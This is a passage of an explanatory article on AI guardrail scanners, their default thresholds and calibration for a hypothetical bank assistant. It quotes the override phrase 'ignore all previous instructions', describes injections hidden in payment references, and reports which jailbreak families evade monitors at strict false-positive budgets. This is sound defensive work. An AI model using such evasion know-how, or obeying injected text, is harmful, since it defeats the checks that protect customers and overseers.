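# Testing default AI guardrails and their thresholds for a particular deployment

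## What are rails, scanners and default thresholds?

A rail is an automatic check that a developer puts around a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It can block, flag, change or reroute a user's message, the model's reply, or a tool call, which is a request from the model to other software. Developers can write their own rails, but cloud providers, security firms and open-source libraries also offer ready-made ones, usually with default settings. "Guardrail", "filter" and "validator" mean much the same thing, while Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI models, reserves "guardrail model" for the classifier that makes the decision.

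Many rails are scanners, which score a text for one risk, such as toxicity, personal data or prompt injection (text that tries to replace the developer's instructions to the model). The threshold is the score at which the scanner triggers an action. The defaults are the threshold, list of risks and action that apply if the deploying team changes nothing.

A hypothetical retail bank has an assistant on its website that answers questions about cards and payments and can look up a customer's balance. The bank's developers have switched on a vendor's rails and kept the default settings. Whether that was reasonable depends on what the settings mean and where they came from.

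### One message, there and back

A customer writes, "Your new letter says to ignore the previous instructions for activating my card. Which ones do I follow?" The question is harmless, but it contains most of the classic attack phrase "ignore all previous instructions", which Cloudflare's *Prompt injection detection* gives as an example of a clearly malicious prompt.

The application sends the message through an input rail before it reaches the model. If the message passes, the model drafts an answer, and an output rail checks the draft, for example for another customer's account number, before the user sees anything. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes the same sequence for Google's screening service, which may pass on a cleaned-up copy of the text at each stage.

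NVIDIA's *Use Jailbreak Detection Heuristics* shows the log of a request passing through NeMo Guardrails, the company's open-source rail library. The question "What can you help me with?" first went through a check for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model past its safety rules. Later steps identified the user's intent, chose the next action, generated the reply and checked it. The jailbreak check blocked a gibberish-padded request for a plan to steal from a charity, and the library never called the model.

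An application can respond to a flag in several ways besides blocking the message. AWS's *Create your guardrail* describes filters that remove or mask sensitive information, so a card number could be removed or masked while the rest of the question goes through. A rail can also simply log the flag, which Google Cloud calls "Inspect only", AWS "Detect (no action)" and Databricks dry-run mode. *Calibrating SusFactor for Your Traffic*, a guide to 0DIN's prompt scanner, suggests sending mid-range scores to a human reviewer. The application can also pass the message to another model, such as one with no access to account data. If the rail blocks the customer with the letter, she gets a refusal and probably has to make a phone call, whereas if it only logs the flag, her message goes through as usual.

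The default action matters as much as the default threshold. Guardrails AI's *Prompt Injection Detector* ships with the action "noop" (short for "no operation"), which lets the program continue after a failed check, so the rail stops nothing unless a team changes the default. According to NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, when a scanner is down, NeMo's jailbreak rail logs the failure, lets the request through and returns no error to the caller.

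### Four ways to build a rail

The simplest rail is a pattern rule, such as one that matches sixteen digits in the format of a card number, or a list of banned words. Anyone can read the rule to see why it fired, but can also get around it by rewording. NeMo's jailbreak heuristics are slightly more complex rules that apply fixed formulas to perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts a text (low for fluent prose, high for gibberish).

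Small classifiers learn from examples that people have labelled as attacks or harmless. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes two, with 86 million and 22 million parameters, which label a prompt "benign" or "malicious". They process at most 512 tokens at a time, roughly 2,000 characters, so longer messages must be split. Meta recommends further training on data from the application, which a team using the defaults will not have done. These models are attractive because they are fast. Protect AI's *Prompt Injection Scanner*, part of the open-source toolkit LLM Guard, uses a similar classifier, and Protect AI measured average times from 8 to 421 milliseconds depending on the hardware.

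A guard language model is a larger model trained to classify text against a built-in list of harms. Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a catalogue entry for one of Meta's guard models, lists 14 categories, including violent crimes, defamation, specialized advice and privacy. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* gives the instructions, which tell the model to write "safe" or "unsafe" on the first line and, if unsafe, to list the violated categories on the next. A developer can also get a score by using the probability that the model computes for "unsafe" as the first token. According to figures that NVIDIA reproduces, the later Llama Guard 4 caught 69% of unsafe English replies in Meta's in-house test set and wrongly flagged 11% of safe ones.

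The remaining option is to write instructions for a general-purpose model and ask it for a verdict. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* works this way, checking whether each tool call fits the user's request. OpenAI's example of a failure is an assistant that is asked about the weather in Tokyo and tries to wire money to an unknown recipient. The bank could describe its own policy in plain English and have a working rail the same afternoon, but the rail would be slow. With OpenAI's default judging model, the median check takes about 1.5 seconds.

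### From a score to two kinds of error

0DIN's rule for SusFactor is typical. The scanner returns a number between 0 and 1, and the application treats anything at or above the threshold as an attack. A lower threshold catches more attacks and flags more innocent people; a higher one does the reverse. (Details differ even here. In Guardrails AI's detector, a score exactly equal to the threshold passes.)

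0DIN reports that SusFactor, at its default threshold of 0.5, catches 88% of attacks and flags 9% of harmless prompts. Suppose it had the same rates on 10,000 messages to the bank, 100 of them attacks.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| Harmless | 891 | 9,009 | 9,900 |
| All messages | 979 | 9,021 | 10,000 |

All the basic measures come out of this table.

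- The false-positive rate is the share of harmless messages that the rail flags: 891 of 9,900, or 9%.
- The miss rate is the share of attacks that pass: 12 of 100, or 12%.
- The detection rate is one minus the miss rate, here 88%. Many sources call it recall.
- Precision is the share of flagged messages that deserved the flag: 88 of 979, also about 9%. The match with the false-positive rate is a coincidence.
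- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is in fact hostile, here 1%.

A scanner's false-positive rate and detection rate at one fixed threshold make up its operating point. Each rate is calculated from a single row of the table, so neither changes if attacks become more or less common. Precision does change, because it is calculated from a column, which includes both attacks and harmless messages. If half of the 10,000 messages were attacks, the same scanner would flag 4,400 attacks and 450 harmless messages, for a precision of 91%. At a 1% base rate, ten out of eleven flags are false alarms. 0DIN concludes that its own default is not a safe setting for unsupervised blocking on realistic traffic.

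Accuracy, the share of all messages that a rail classifies correctly, is a poor guide when attacks are rare. NVIDIA's *Evaluate NeMo Guardrails Library Performance* reports a January 2024 test of two rails on ToxicChat, a public set of 10,165 user messages, 730 of them harmful. Llama Guard's accuracy was 94.4%, but a rail that flagged nothing would have scored 92.8%. The other rail, a general model instructed to check the input, had an accuracy of only 66.5% but caught 85% of the harmful messages, while Llama Guard caught 44%. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that were harmful, was 0.16, against 0.67 for Llama Guard. These figures imply that it flagged about 35% of harmless messages and Llama Guard under 2%. Both models are long out of date.

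Benchmark tables often lead with AUROC, the probability that a scanner scores a random bad item above a random harmless one. A perfect scanner has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures how well a scanner ranks items across all thresholds, so a scanner with a high AUROC can still detect little at a particular threshold. OpenAI tested its detector on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of them bad. With GPT-4.1 nano as the judge, the detector had an AUROC of 0.943 but caught none of the bad conversations at a false-positive rate of 1%. With GPT-4.1 mini, it had an AUROC of 0.993 and caught 98.6% under the same limit. That limit allowed five false positives among the 500 harmless conversations. Nano probably gave its highest score to more than five of them, in which case any threshold low enough to catch an attack would have exceeded the limit.

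### What the products ship with

Some products provide example settings rather than true defaults. OpenAI makes the threshold a required field and uses 0.7 in its sample configuration. Protect AI shows 0.5 in a usage example, and Cloudflare offers a few example rules. Developers in a hurry paste samples, so a sample can become a default even if the vendor didn't intend it.

Other vendors set a default threshold for the buyer. Check Point's *AI Guardrails*, formerly sold as Lakera Guard, has four levels, from L1 ("Lenient") to L4 ("Paranoid"). The default is L4, where Check Point tells customers to expect more false positives. Microsoft applies a Medium threshold for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm to almost every model on its Azure OpenAI service. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes four filter strengths without naming a default. Turbot's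 *Control*, documentation for a third-party tool that manages cloud settings, lists the AWS console's defaults as Medium for harmful content and High for prompt attacks.

| Product | Scale | Default or sample setting | To make it stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, from Protect AI | Risk score, 0 to 1 | 0.5 (usage example) | Lower the number |
| SusFactor, from 0DIN | Suspicion score, 0 to 1 | 0.5 (default) | Lower the number |
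| OpenAI Guardrails | Confidence, 0 to 1 | 0.7 (sample; no default) | Lower the number |
| Guardrails AI detector | Score, 0 to 1 | 0.8, no action (default) | Lower the number |
| NeMo Guardrails, from NVIDIA | Length divided by perplexity | 89.79 (default) | Lower the number |
| Check Point AI Guardrails | Levels L1 to L4 | L4 (default) | Raise the level |
| Cloudflare | Score, 1 to 99, low means attack | Block below 20 (example rule) | Raise the number |
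| Model Armor, from Google Cloud | Confidence: High, Medium, Low | Medium for injection, High for hate and harassment (suggested start) | Move towards Low |
| Bedrock Guardrails, from AWS | Strength: None to High | Medium for harms, High for prompt attacks (per Turbot) | Move towards High |
| Azure OpenAI, from Microsoft | Severity: Safe to High | Medium for four harms; no severity level for jailbreaks | Move towards Low |

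The names of settings, like the numbers, mean different things in different products. "High" is the most lenient setting in Google's service, where the filter acts only when it has high confidence of a violation, but it is the strictest in AWS's. A developer who moved the bank's assistant from one service to the other and kept the setting on "High" would therefore switch between the most lenient and the strictest filtering. Cloudflare gives lower scores to likelier attacks, the reverse of most products, so a rule copied from another product that blocked everything above 50 would turn away the bank's ordinary customers and admit the attackers.

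The scales also measure different things. Check Point, Google and AWS grade confidence, or how likely a text is to violate the rule. Microsoft's harm filters grade severity, or how bad the text is. Microsoft gives "I hate you! You are so stupid." as an example of Low severity in the hate category. If a bank customer typed that after a declined payment, the message would pass at the Medium default. A filter that grades confidence could well give it a very high score, because it is plainly an insult, and block it even on a lenient setting.

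Thresholds can't be compared directly across the four products that use a scale from 0 to 1, because each scanner distributes its scores differently. Guardrails AI's 0.8 may be stricter or more lenient than 0DIN's 0.5. In its *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, Mozilla.ai's library of rails, any-guardrail, treats two results as comparable only if they share the dataset version, the labelling, the metric, the way of setting the threshold and the test software. The library's *Prompt Guard 2* page shows how much results can differ between datasets. With its built-in cut-off, Meta's classifier caught 97% of the attacks in one collection. On another, its F1 score, an average of precision and detection rate that leans towards the lower of the two, was 0.24, which means that precision, detection rate or both were no higher than 24%.

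The same threshold can even have different effects in different versions of one product. Protect AI's *Changelog* for LLM Guard lists "new logic to calculate the risk score" as a breaking change in version 0.3.16, released in May 2025. A team that kept its threshold at 0.5 through the upgrade may have seen different behaviour afterwards.

### Who picks the number

NVIDIA is unusually open about how it chose the default threshold of 89.79. Its developers gathered jailbreaks from three public collections (AdvBench, ToxicChat and JailbreakChat) and harmless prompts from the same collections, plus 1,000 from another public set, Dolly-15k. They scored each prompt by dividing its length by its perplexity, and set the threshold at the jailbreaks' average score. A few enormous scores pull that average far above the median of 47.32, so the default catches only 31.19% of the jailbreaks, with a false-positive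 rate of 7.44%. A bank would probably not choose that trade-off. The formula also gives higher scores to long, fluent text. If length is counted in characters, a 2,000-character letter of complaint with a perplexity of 20 scores 100 and is flagged as a jailbreak attempt. NVIDIA adds that the check is for English only and will flag far more harmless text in other languages or in code.

NeMo's companion check flags text whose opening or closing stretch has a perplexity above 1,845.65. Its reported results are much better, with 49 of 50 attacks that begin or end in machine-made gibberish caught and a false-positive rate of 0.04%. But NVIDIA set the threshold at the second-lowest value among those same 50 attacks, so catching 49 of them was nearly guaranteed.

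A vendor knows how its scanner scores the vendor's own test data, and may have heard complaints from other customers. It cannot know how many of the bank's messages are attacks, which languages customers write in, whether the assistant can only quote opening hours or can also move money, or whether a flag leads to a refusal or to human review. 0DIN calls its own default "almost certainly not the best choice for your specific application". Vendors also change the settings they show as examples. The sample configuration in Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* now sets prompt-injection detection to High, the most lenient level, while an earlier version used "Low and above", the strictest. Some vendors supply tools for checking a setting, such as NeMo's evaluation commands and a Lakera view that compares flagging rates across its four levels.

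### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Vendors and researchers use the word "calibrated" for two different properties, and a scanner can have either without the other.

In statistics, a score is calibrated if it is a true probability: of all the messages that score 0.9, nine in ten are attacks. Few of the scores in the table come with any such promise, and a promise would not travel well anyway. Suppose a scanner's scores are true probabilities on a test set that is half attacks. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1 that the message is an attack. At the bank, harmless messages outnumber attacks 99 to 1, so the odds for the same score drop to 9 to 99, or about 8%. The score would have to reach 0.99 before an attack was as likely as not. (This assumes that only the mix differs, and that the bank's attacks and harmless messages look like the ones in the test set.)

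When 0DIN writes about "calibrating" SusFactor, it means choosing a threshold. A team can start from a false-positive budget, the highest false-positive rate it will accept. If the bank's budget is 1%, its developers can score 1,000 harmless messages, called the calibration set, and put the threshold just above the eleventh-highest score, so that ten messages are over it. This works with any scores that tend to be higher for attacks, even if they aren't probabilities. For example, if the developers squared every score, the results could no longer be read as probabilities, but squaring the threshold too would leave the same messages over it. 0DIN warns that SusFactor's scores bunch up near 0 and 1, so a very low false-positive rate requires a threshold near 0.99, which greatly reduces the share of attacks detected.

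The budget limits only wrongful blocks, so the developers have to measure attack detection separately. The limit holds only while the 1,000 messages resemble the ones customers send later.

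## Does a threshold set on standard test prompts hold on real traffic?

Before launch, the bank has no customer messages to test with, so its developers will probably set the threshold on a public collection of harmless prompts. On real customer messages, the false-positive rate can be several times the one the developers chose. Raising the threshold to correct it can make the guardrail miss a large share of the attacks it used to catch.

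### From a budget to a threshold

The general rule behind the earlier example, with 1,000 messages and a 1% budget, is to set the threshold for a budget a at the (1 − a) quantile of the calibration scores, so that a fraction 1 − a of the scores are at or below it. With 200 harmless prompts and a 5% budget, the threshold is the 190th-lowest score, and the rail flags the ten prompts that score above it.

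Those ten make a false-positive rate of exactly 5% only because the developers set the threshold to produce that rate. Even a scanner that scored prompts at random would get 5% under this rule.

A threshold's false-positive rate is harder to predict when many texts share a score. In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 how likely each email in a public collection was to be phishing, and got only 11 different values. A threshold tuned for 1% false positives on one part of the collection flagged 4% of the legitimate emails in another part. A small classifier with 1,176 different scores, tuned in the same way, flagged 0.8%. Bista and colleagues attribute the higher rate to the coarse scores, which are a risk for any guardrail that asks a general-purpose model for a number.

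A bigger problem is that the threshold stays fixed while the traffic changes. Suppose the harmless calibration prompts' scores follow a bell curve. A 5% budget then puts the threshold 1.64 standard deviations above the average. If the scores of customers' harmless messages follow a curve of the same shape but average half a standard deviation higher, 12.6% of those messages exceed the threshold. If they average a full standard deviation higher, 26% do. With a 1% budget, the rates would be 3.4% and 9.2%, which are lower but proportionally further over budget, at about three and nine times the intended rate.

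Real scores rarely follow a bell curve, but the possible rise in false positives has a limit whatever the shape. Bista and colleagues note that the false-positive rate can rise by as much as the total variation distance between the calibration prompts and the live harmless messages. This distance is the largest gap between the shares of the two groups that meet any one condition. If it is ten percentage points, a false-positive rate set at 1% could rise to 11%. The bank can't know the distance before it has seen some traffic.

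### Curated prompts and real users

In November 2026, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, measured how far the rate moves for jailbreak detectors. They tested four detectors that read a model's internals, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt:

- MTK compares a prompt with a bank of reference prompts at each layer of the model.
- GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, which measure how the model's parameters bear on a reply, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
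- HiddenDetect measures how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when it refuses a request.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on the internal states.

A fifth detector, windowed perplexity, reads only the text and served as a baseline. Tehabsim and colleagues tested all five with four chat models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna) against twelve families of published jailbreaks.

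The study focuses most on MTK, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* bases the method on the idea that a harmless prompt stays close to other harmless prompts from layer to layer, while a jailbreak drifts between harmful and harmless neighbours. At each layer, MTK ranks 1,600 reference prompts, half of them harmless, by their distance from the new prompt and records the ranks of the nearest harmless ones. An anomaly detector trained on harmless prompts turns the sequence of ranks into a score. Zhang and colleagues used 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions, to set a threshold for a 5% budget, and report that MTK detected 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2.

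Tehabsim and colleagues roughly reproduced that result. With a threshold set on 200 Dolly prompts, MTK caught 92.9% of one attack family on Llama 2 and flagged about 5% of other Dolly prompts. They then applied the Dolly thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. On ToxicChat, MTK flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of these prompts, depending on the chat model. On WildChat, a log of conversations with ChatGPT, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and chat model exceeded the 5% limit on flagged harmless prompts. The exception was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts but caught only 3.7% of attacks.

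All the Llama 2 results use a nominal budget of 5%, including those from after the researchers set the threshold again on ToxicChat prompts.

| Detector | ToxicChat flagged, Dolly threshold | WildChat flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
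| GradSafe | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

Some of the overshoot could be luck, since 200 prompts are a small sample. But if Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were interchangeable, chance would push the measured rate above about 9% only one time in twenty. On ToxicChat, 16 of the 20 combinations exceeded that rate. The size of the calibration set doesn't explain the overshoot either. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold on equally small samples from ToxicChat, the false-positive rate was still lower than with Dolly. They also removed WildChat prompts that contained obvious jailbreak phrases, but this made little difference to the results.

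The more likely explanation is that Dolly prompts are unusually easy. They score lower than real users' prompts, so they produce a low threshold. For MTK and the linear probe, the threshold is also low because 300 of the 800 harmless reference prompts come from Dolly, although the calibration prompts were different ones. A vendor that trains and calibrates on the same collection has the same problem, and a customer may have no way of finding out.

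It is uncertain how much of this applies to the bank. The four chat models are small and date from 2023 and 2024, and a company that uses a model through an API usually can't read its internals. ToxicChat and WildChat are also imperfect stand-ins for a deployment, because people trying out a public chatbot write fiction, paste code and test its limits, which few bank customers do. The bank's false-positive rate might change less than these did, or change for other reasons, such as a wave of angry messages after an outage. The study does show that a detector can stay within its false-positive budget on one set of harmless prompts and exceed it fivefold on another.

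### What the corrected threshold costs

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false-positive rates back near 5% but lowered detection, as the last two columns of the table show. On Llama 2, MTK's average detection rate across the twelve families fell from 96.5% to 57.0%. On the other three chat models, its rate at the corrected threshold was between 55.4% and 74.2%. The earlier figure of more than 90% had depended on a threshold that flagged almost a quarter of real users' harmless prompts.

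The gaps are larger for some attack families than the averages suggest. One family, SAA, adds a machine-optimised string of characters to a harmful request. On Llama 2, MTK had an AUROC of 0.942 for SAA but detected only 11.4% of SAA prompts. On Llama 3, the AUROC was 0.918 and the detection rate was 0.2%. All the published SAA prompts make the same request, so Tehabsim and colleagues built 850 more with different requests, and MTK did no better on them. When they deleted the added string, MTK's detection rate on Llama 2 rose from 11.2% to 93.5%, so the string had been preventing MTK from recognising the requests.

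A guardrail can have an AUROC of 0.942 and still catch only one attack in nine. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It weights all false-positive rates from 0 to 100% equally, but a team that can accept a rate of at most 5% can use only the first twentieth of the curve's width.

Against SAA on Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of attacks at a measured false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. Most attacks therefore scored in the narrow band between the thresholds for those two rates, and the higher threshold missed them. Every attack still scored higher than at least 92.4% of harmless prompts, which guarantees an AUROC of about 0.92. If scores for attacks and harmless prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.942 would have meant a detection rate of about 72% at a 5% false-positive budget.

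Accepting 7.6% to catch everything works only if the bank knows in advance which attacks it will face and where their scores lie. Other attack families had steep stretches elsewhere.

Detection was worse under a stricter false-positive budget. At 1%, no internal detector averaged more than 41.6% detection across the twelve families on any chat model. MTK on Llama 3 had the highest average AUROC in the study, 0.962, but detected only 17.4% of attacks. A higher AUROC did not always mean better detection at this budget. On Llama 2, MTK had an average AUROC of 0.935 and caught 12.5% of attacks, while the perplexity baseline caught 17.1% with an average AUROC of 0.574, barely better than guessing. The perplexity baseline is useless against fluent jailbreaks, but it gives gibberish such extreme scores that it caught every SAA attack. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) reports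 a similar pattern for prompt injection, where some detectors that ranked prompts reasonably well performed poorly at strict false-positive limits.

These detection rates would probably be lower in practice, because the attackers in the study used published jailbreaks and did not try to evade the detectors. However, the researchers had to adapt HiddenDetect, and GradSafe for three of the chat models, which may partly explain those detectors' weak results.

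Detection also depends on the choice of reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's harmful reference prompts with prompts in the style of SAA and set the threshold again. On Llama 3, detection of SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change lowered the average for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5%. A vendor that updates its reference data to cover a new attack may therefore make the guardrail worse at detecting other attacks, even if it keeps the false-positive rate within its limit.

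### The same problem in ready-made scanners

The bank is more likely to install a scanner such as Protect AI's or Meta's than a research detector. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for Protect AI's prompt-injection classifier and both versions of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 so that each flagged 1% of 399 harmless prompts from a standard collection, then applied the same thresholds to other harmless text.

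| Harmless text | Protect AI | Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | Prompt Guard 2 (22M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts used to set the threshold | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Harmless prompts from a jailbreak collection | 1.3% | 16.6% | 19.6% |
| Emails and tables | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |
| Harmless prompts with typical attack words | 46.0% | 19.2% | 13.0% |

No single correction factor would have fixed these thresholds. On the second set, Protect AI's classifier stayed very close to its target rate, while both Meta models went far over. On the emails and tables, Protect AI's classifier flagged two fifths, while the smaller Meta model flagged under 3%. Halving the budget as a safety margin would have helped in one case and hardly at all in another.

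The table does not predict what a customer would see with the default settings. To reach 1% on the first set, Biswas had to use thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, far below the 0.5 in Protect AI's example, and a higher threshold would flag fewer prompts. Each threshold depended on the four highest-scoring prompts out of 399. The last row is a deliberately hard test, and resetting the threshold may not be enough to pass such a test. For one detector in *PIDS-Bench* (2026), no threshold brought false positives on such prompts down to 5% while still catching half the attacks.

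The difficulty of a question can affect a guardrail's false-positive rate more than its topic does. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic reports that its classifiers flagged 1.5% of the harmless chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a harder one. A false-positive rate for "chemistry questions" would therefore mean little without the name of the question set.

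Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, a security company that sells its own AI security products, sent 1,000 harmless prompts to three unnamed cloud platforms for *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* The platforms' input filters blocked 1, 6 and 131 of them. Every prompt blocked on the first two platforms was a request to review ordinary code. The third platform also blocked some code-review requests, but 95 of its 131 blocked prompts were maths questions. The same filter would therefore have very different false-positive rates for a maths tutor and a bank. The tests took place before March 10, 2025, with every safety filter turned on at its strictest level, so these are not the rates of the default settings.

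### New tasks from the same users

Traffic can change even if the users and the application stay the same. Xiao (2026), in *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, tested DonkeyRail, a public rail meant to stop malicious instructions from spreading between email assistants. It compares each outgoing reply with the emails the assistant has retrieved, and flags the reply if too much of the wording matches. But people often ask for replies that repeat an email's wording. The legitimate tasks in Xiao's tests included quoting a record and reusing a template, as well as paraphrases and plain acknowledgments.

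Xiao set DonkeyRail's threshold on 192 legitimate replies so that at most three would trigger an alert, and none did. The next 192 replies involved the same four kinds of task, but with newly worded requests and source records in a different format. DonkeyRail flagged 15 (7.8%) when GPT-6 Luna wrote the replies and 69 (35.9%) when GPT-6.1 Sol did. Of the 19 replies that passed a working malicious instruction on to later assistants, it caught 11 at the default threshold of 0.5 but only one at the new, stricter threshold.

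In an earlier run, Xiao used the same request templates for calibration and testing. The recalibrated rail raised no false alerts, but it also caught none of the 13 working attacks. A developer who wrote a few templates, filled them with different names and amounts, and split the results in half would also have seen no false alerts. The experiment is small and artificial, and half of the main run's legitimate tasks required heavy copying, so 35.9% is not an estimate for real email. But the bank's assistant will often, and rightly, quote fees and conditions word for word.

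*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) reports the most extreme failure, in a test of scores that build up over a conversation. A threshold of 0.018, set on one safety benchmark, flagged all 120 harmless chat sessions in a sample, while a threshold of 0.994, set on a different benchmark, flagged none of about 1,000 sessions from the same source.

### Borrowing a threshold from other real users

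A team without traffic of its own can get a better threshold from messages sent by another service's users than from curated instructions. Tehabsim and colleagues found that thresholds set on ToxicChat worked better on WildChat than thresholds set on Dolly did. Thresholds set on WildChat also worked better on ToxicChat than Dolly's did, although thresholds didn't transfer exactly between the two.

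*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives an idea of the remaining error with newer models. Karne set the thresholds of seven monitors, including Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless WildChat prompts. The same thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of harmless prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another log of real conversations. That is two to four times the target, about the same ratio as some of the Dolly failures, but it adds one to three false alarms per hundred harmless prompts. The two logs clearly differ. 46% of the WildChat prompts were in English, against 79% of the LMSYS prompts, and 28% of the LMSYS prompts contained markers where someone had removed personal data.

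Correcting even this modest overshoot made Qwen3Guard miss many more harmful requests. Karne had 344 harmful requests that Gemma 4, a current open model, refused when they were blunt but answered when the wording was softer. Qwen3Guard let 245 of them through with its WildChat threshold and 330 with a threshold that held false positives to 1% on LMSYS.

The false positive rate can also be lower on real traffic than on the test set. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built a probe that looks for hacking in the internals of a large current model. They set its thresholds on harmless but difficult sessions, many of them close to the line between defending a system and attacking one. The threshold meant to allow 5% false positives flagged only 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source. The stricter threshold,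 meant to allow 1%, flagged 0.09% of those sessions but 2.0% of a set of harmless security questions.

If the bank's rail used only a tenth of its budget, its threshold would be higher than necessary, and the rail would miss attacks it could have caught within the budget. Customers would have no reason to complain, and the developers might mistake the low number for a success.

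## Do the default risk categories match what the deployment must stop?

A well-chosen threshold does little good if the scanner covers the wrong risk. Vendors choose default categories for a general audience, such as violence, hate and self-harm, but a bank's most expensive mistakes may appear in polite, well-written text. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested four general-purpose guard models on inputs that broke content rules for finance. The best model caught 22% of these inputs with its default categories.

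A team therefore has to write down what it needs to stop before it can judge which rails to use.

### Writing a threat model

A threat model describes in writing what an application must protect, from whom, through which channels, and how bad each failure would be. A few pages would be enough for the retail bank. Someone from compliance and someone who handles complaints should help write them, because developers rarely know the refund rules.

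The bank's assistant receives 50,000 messages a day, about ten of them hostile. (The bank and both figures are invented.) It can answer questions, look up balances, show a logged-in customer's recent payments, read letters that the customer uploads and freeze a card, but it cannot move money.

The bank has to protect its customers' data, money and legal rights, such as the right to a refund for a payment they never authorised. It also has to protect its own reputation and licence. Gehrmann and colleagues point out that most lists of AI risks consider only harm to people, although firms can be harmed too.

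A few users mean harm, such as a fraudster who has logged in with a stolen password or a prankster who wants a screenshot of the assistant swearing. Far more of the trouble will probably come from customers with no ill intent. One asks whether to move her savings into a fund, and the assistant recommends one, though the bank may not have permission to do so. Another asks how long he has to dispute a payment and gets the wrong deadline. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) lists factual errors about regulation, privacy breaches and biased advice as concerns for financial services, all of which can happen without an attacker.

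The assistant reads text that the customer didn't write, as well as the customer's chat messages. Anyone who sends a customer a penny can put a line of text in the payment reference, and that line reaches the model when the customer asks about recent payments. A scanner that checks only the customer's messages would not check that line.

The risk from a failure depends on how likely it is and how much damage it does. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) scores a model's failures by their financial seriousness as well as their number. For a bank, revealing a stranger's balance is a data breach and is more serious than a rude joke that embarrasses the bank for a day. Other safeguards also affect the risk. If the account system returns only the logged-in customer's records, a user who gets the assistant to break its rules still can't see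 anyone else's.

### What the public frameworks add

Three public frameworks can help with parts of this work. OWASP (2026), an open-source security community, publishes a list of the ten biggest security risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection is first in the current edition, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and excessive agency (giving a model more power to act than is safe). According to SC Media, the other seven are compromised suppliers, poisoned data or models, uncontrolled use of computing resources, misinformation, leaks of hidden context, weaknesses in the vector databases that assistants search, and careless handling of the model's output.

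The list can help the team find threats it has forgotten, such as a user who runs up the bank's computing bill with enormous requests. It also shows how much of the job a text scanner can't do, such as reducing an assistant's permissions or vetting a supplier.

The order of OWASP's list is a poor guide to one bank's priorities. OWASP compared its experts' ranking with thousands of real incidents, and the two did not always match. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, although *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reports relatively few recorded cases. Victims may not notice or report them. Misinformation ranks seventh, but according to Invicti, a security vendor, it ranked far higher in the incident record. That record is probably the better guide to misinformation risk for a bank that answers thousands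 of questions about fees and deadlines.

ATLAS, from the US non-profit MITRE, helps teams work out how an attacker would proceed. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, describe it as a knowledge base of adversaries' tactics and techniques against AI systems, with mitigations. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) finds that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. But because ATLAS is about adversaries, it doesn't cover failures that involve no attacker, such as a wrong answer to a customer's honest question.

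The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, is broader. Gehrmann and colleagues cite its point that risk depends on the technology and also on how people use a system, who operates it and in what setting. They add that it is unclear what a "NIST-compliant" system would look like in a particular field.

An American bank also cannot take its tolerances from its regulators' rules on models. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), the federal banking agencies' April 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative AI.

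### The bank's threats and tolerances

The finished threat model can fit in a table. The invented bank chose the percentages below, and another bank could reasonably choose others.

| Threat | Rail and action | What counts as a miss | Tolerable miss rate | Tolerable false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user types a jailbreak or prompt injection | Injection scanner on messages; refuse | The hostile message reaches the model | 20% | 0.1% |
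| Someone hides instructions in a payment reference or letter | Injection scanner on retrieved text; withhold that text | The instructions reach the model | 10% | 0.5% |
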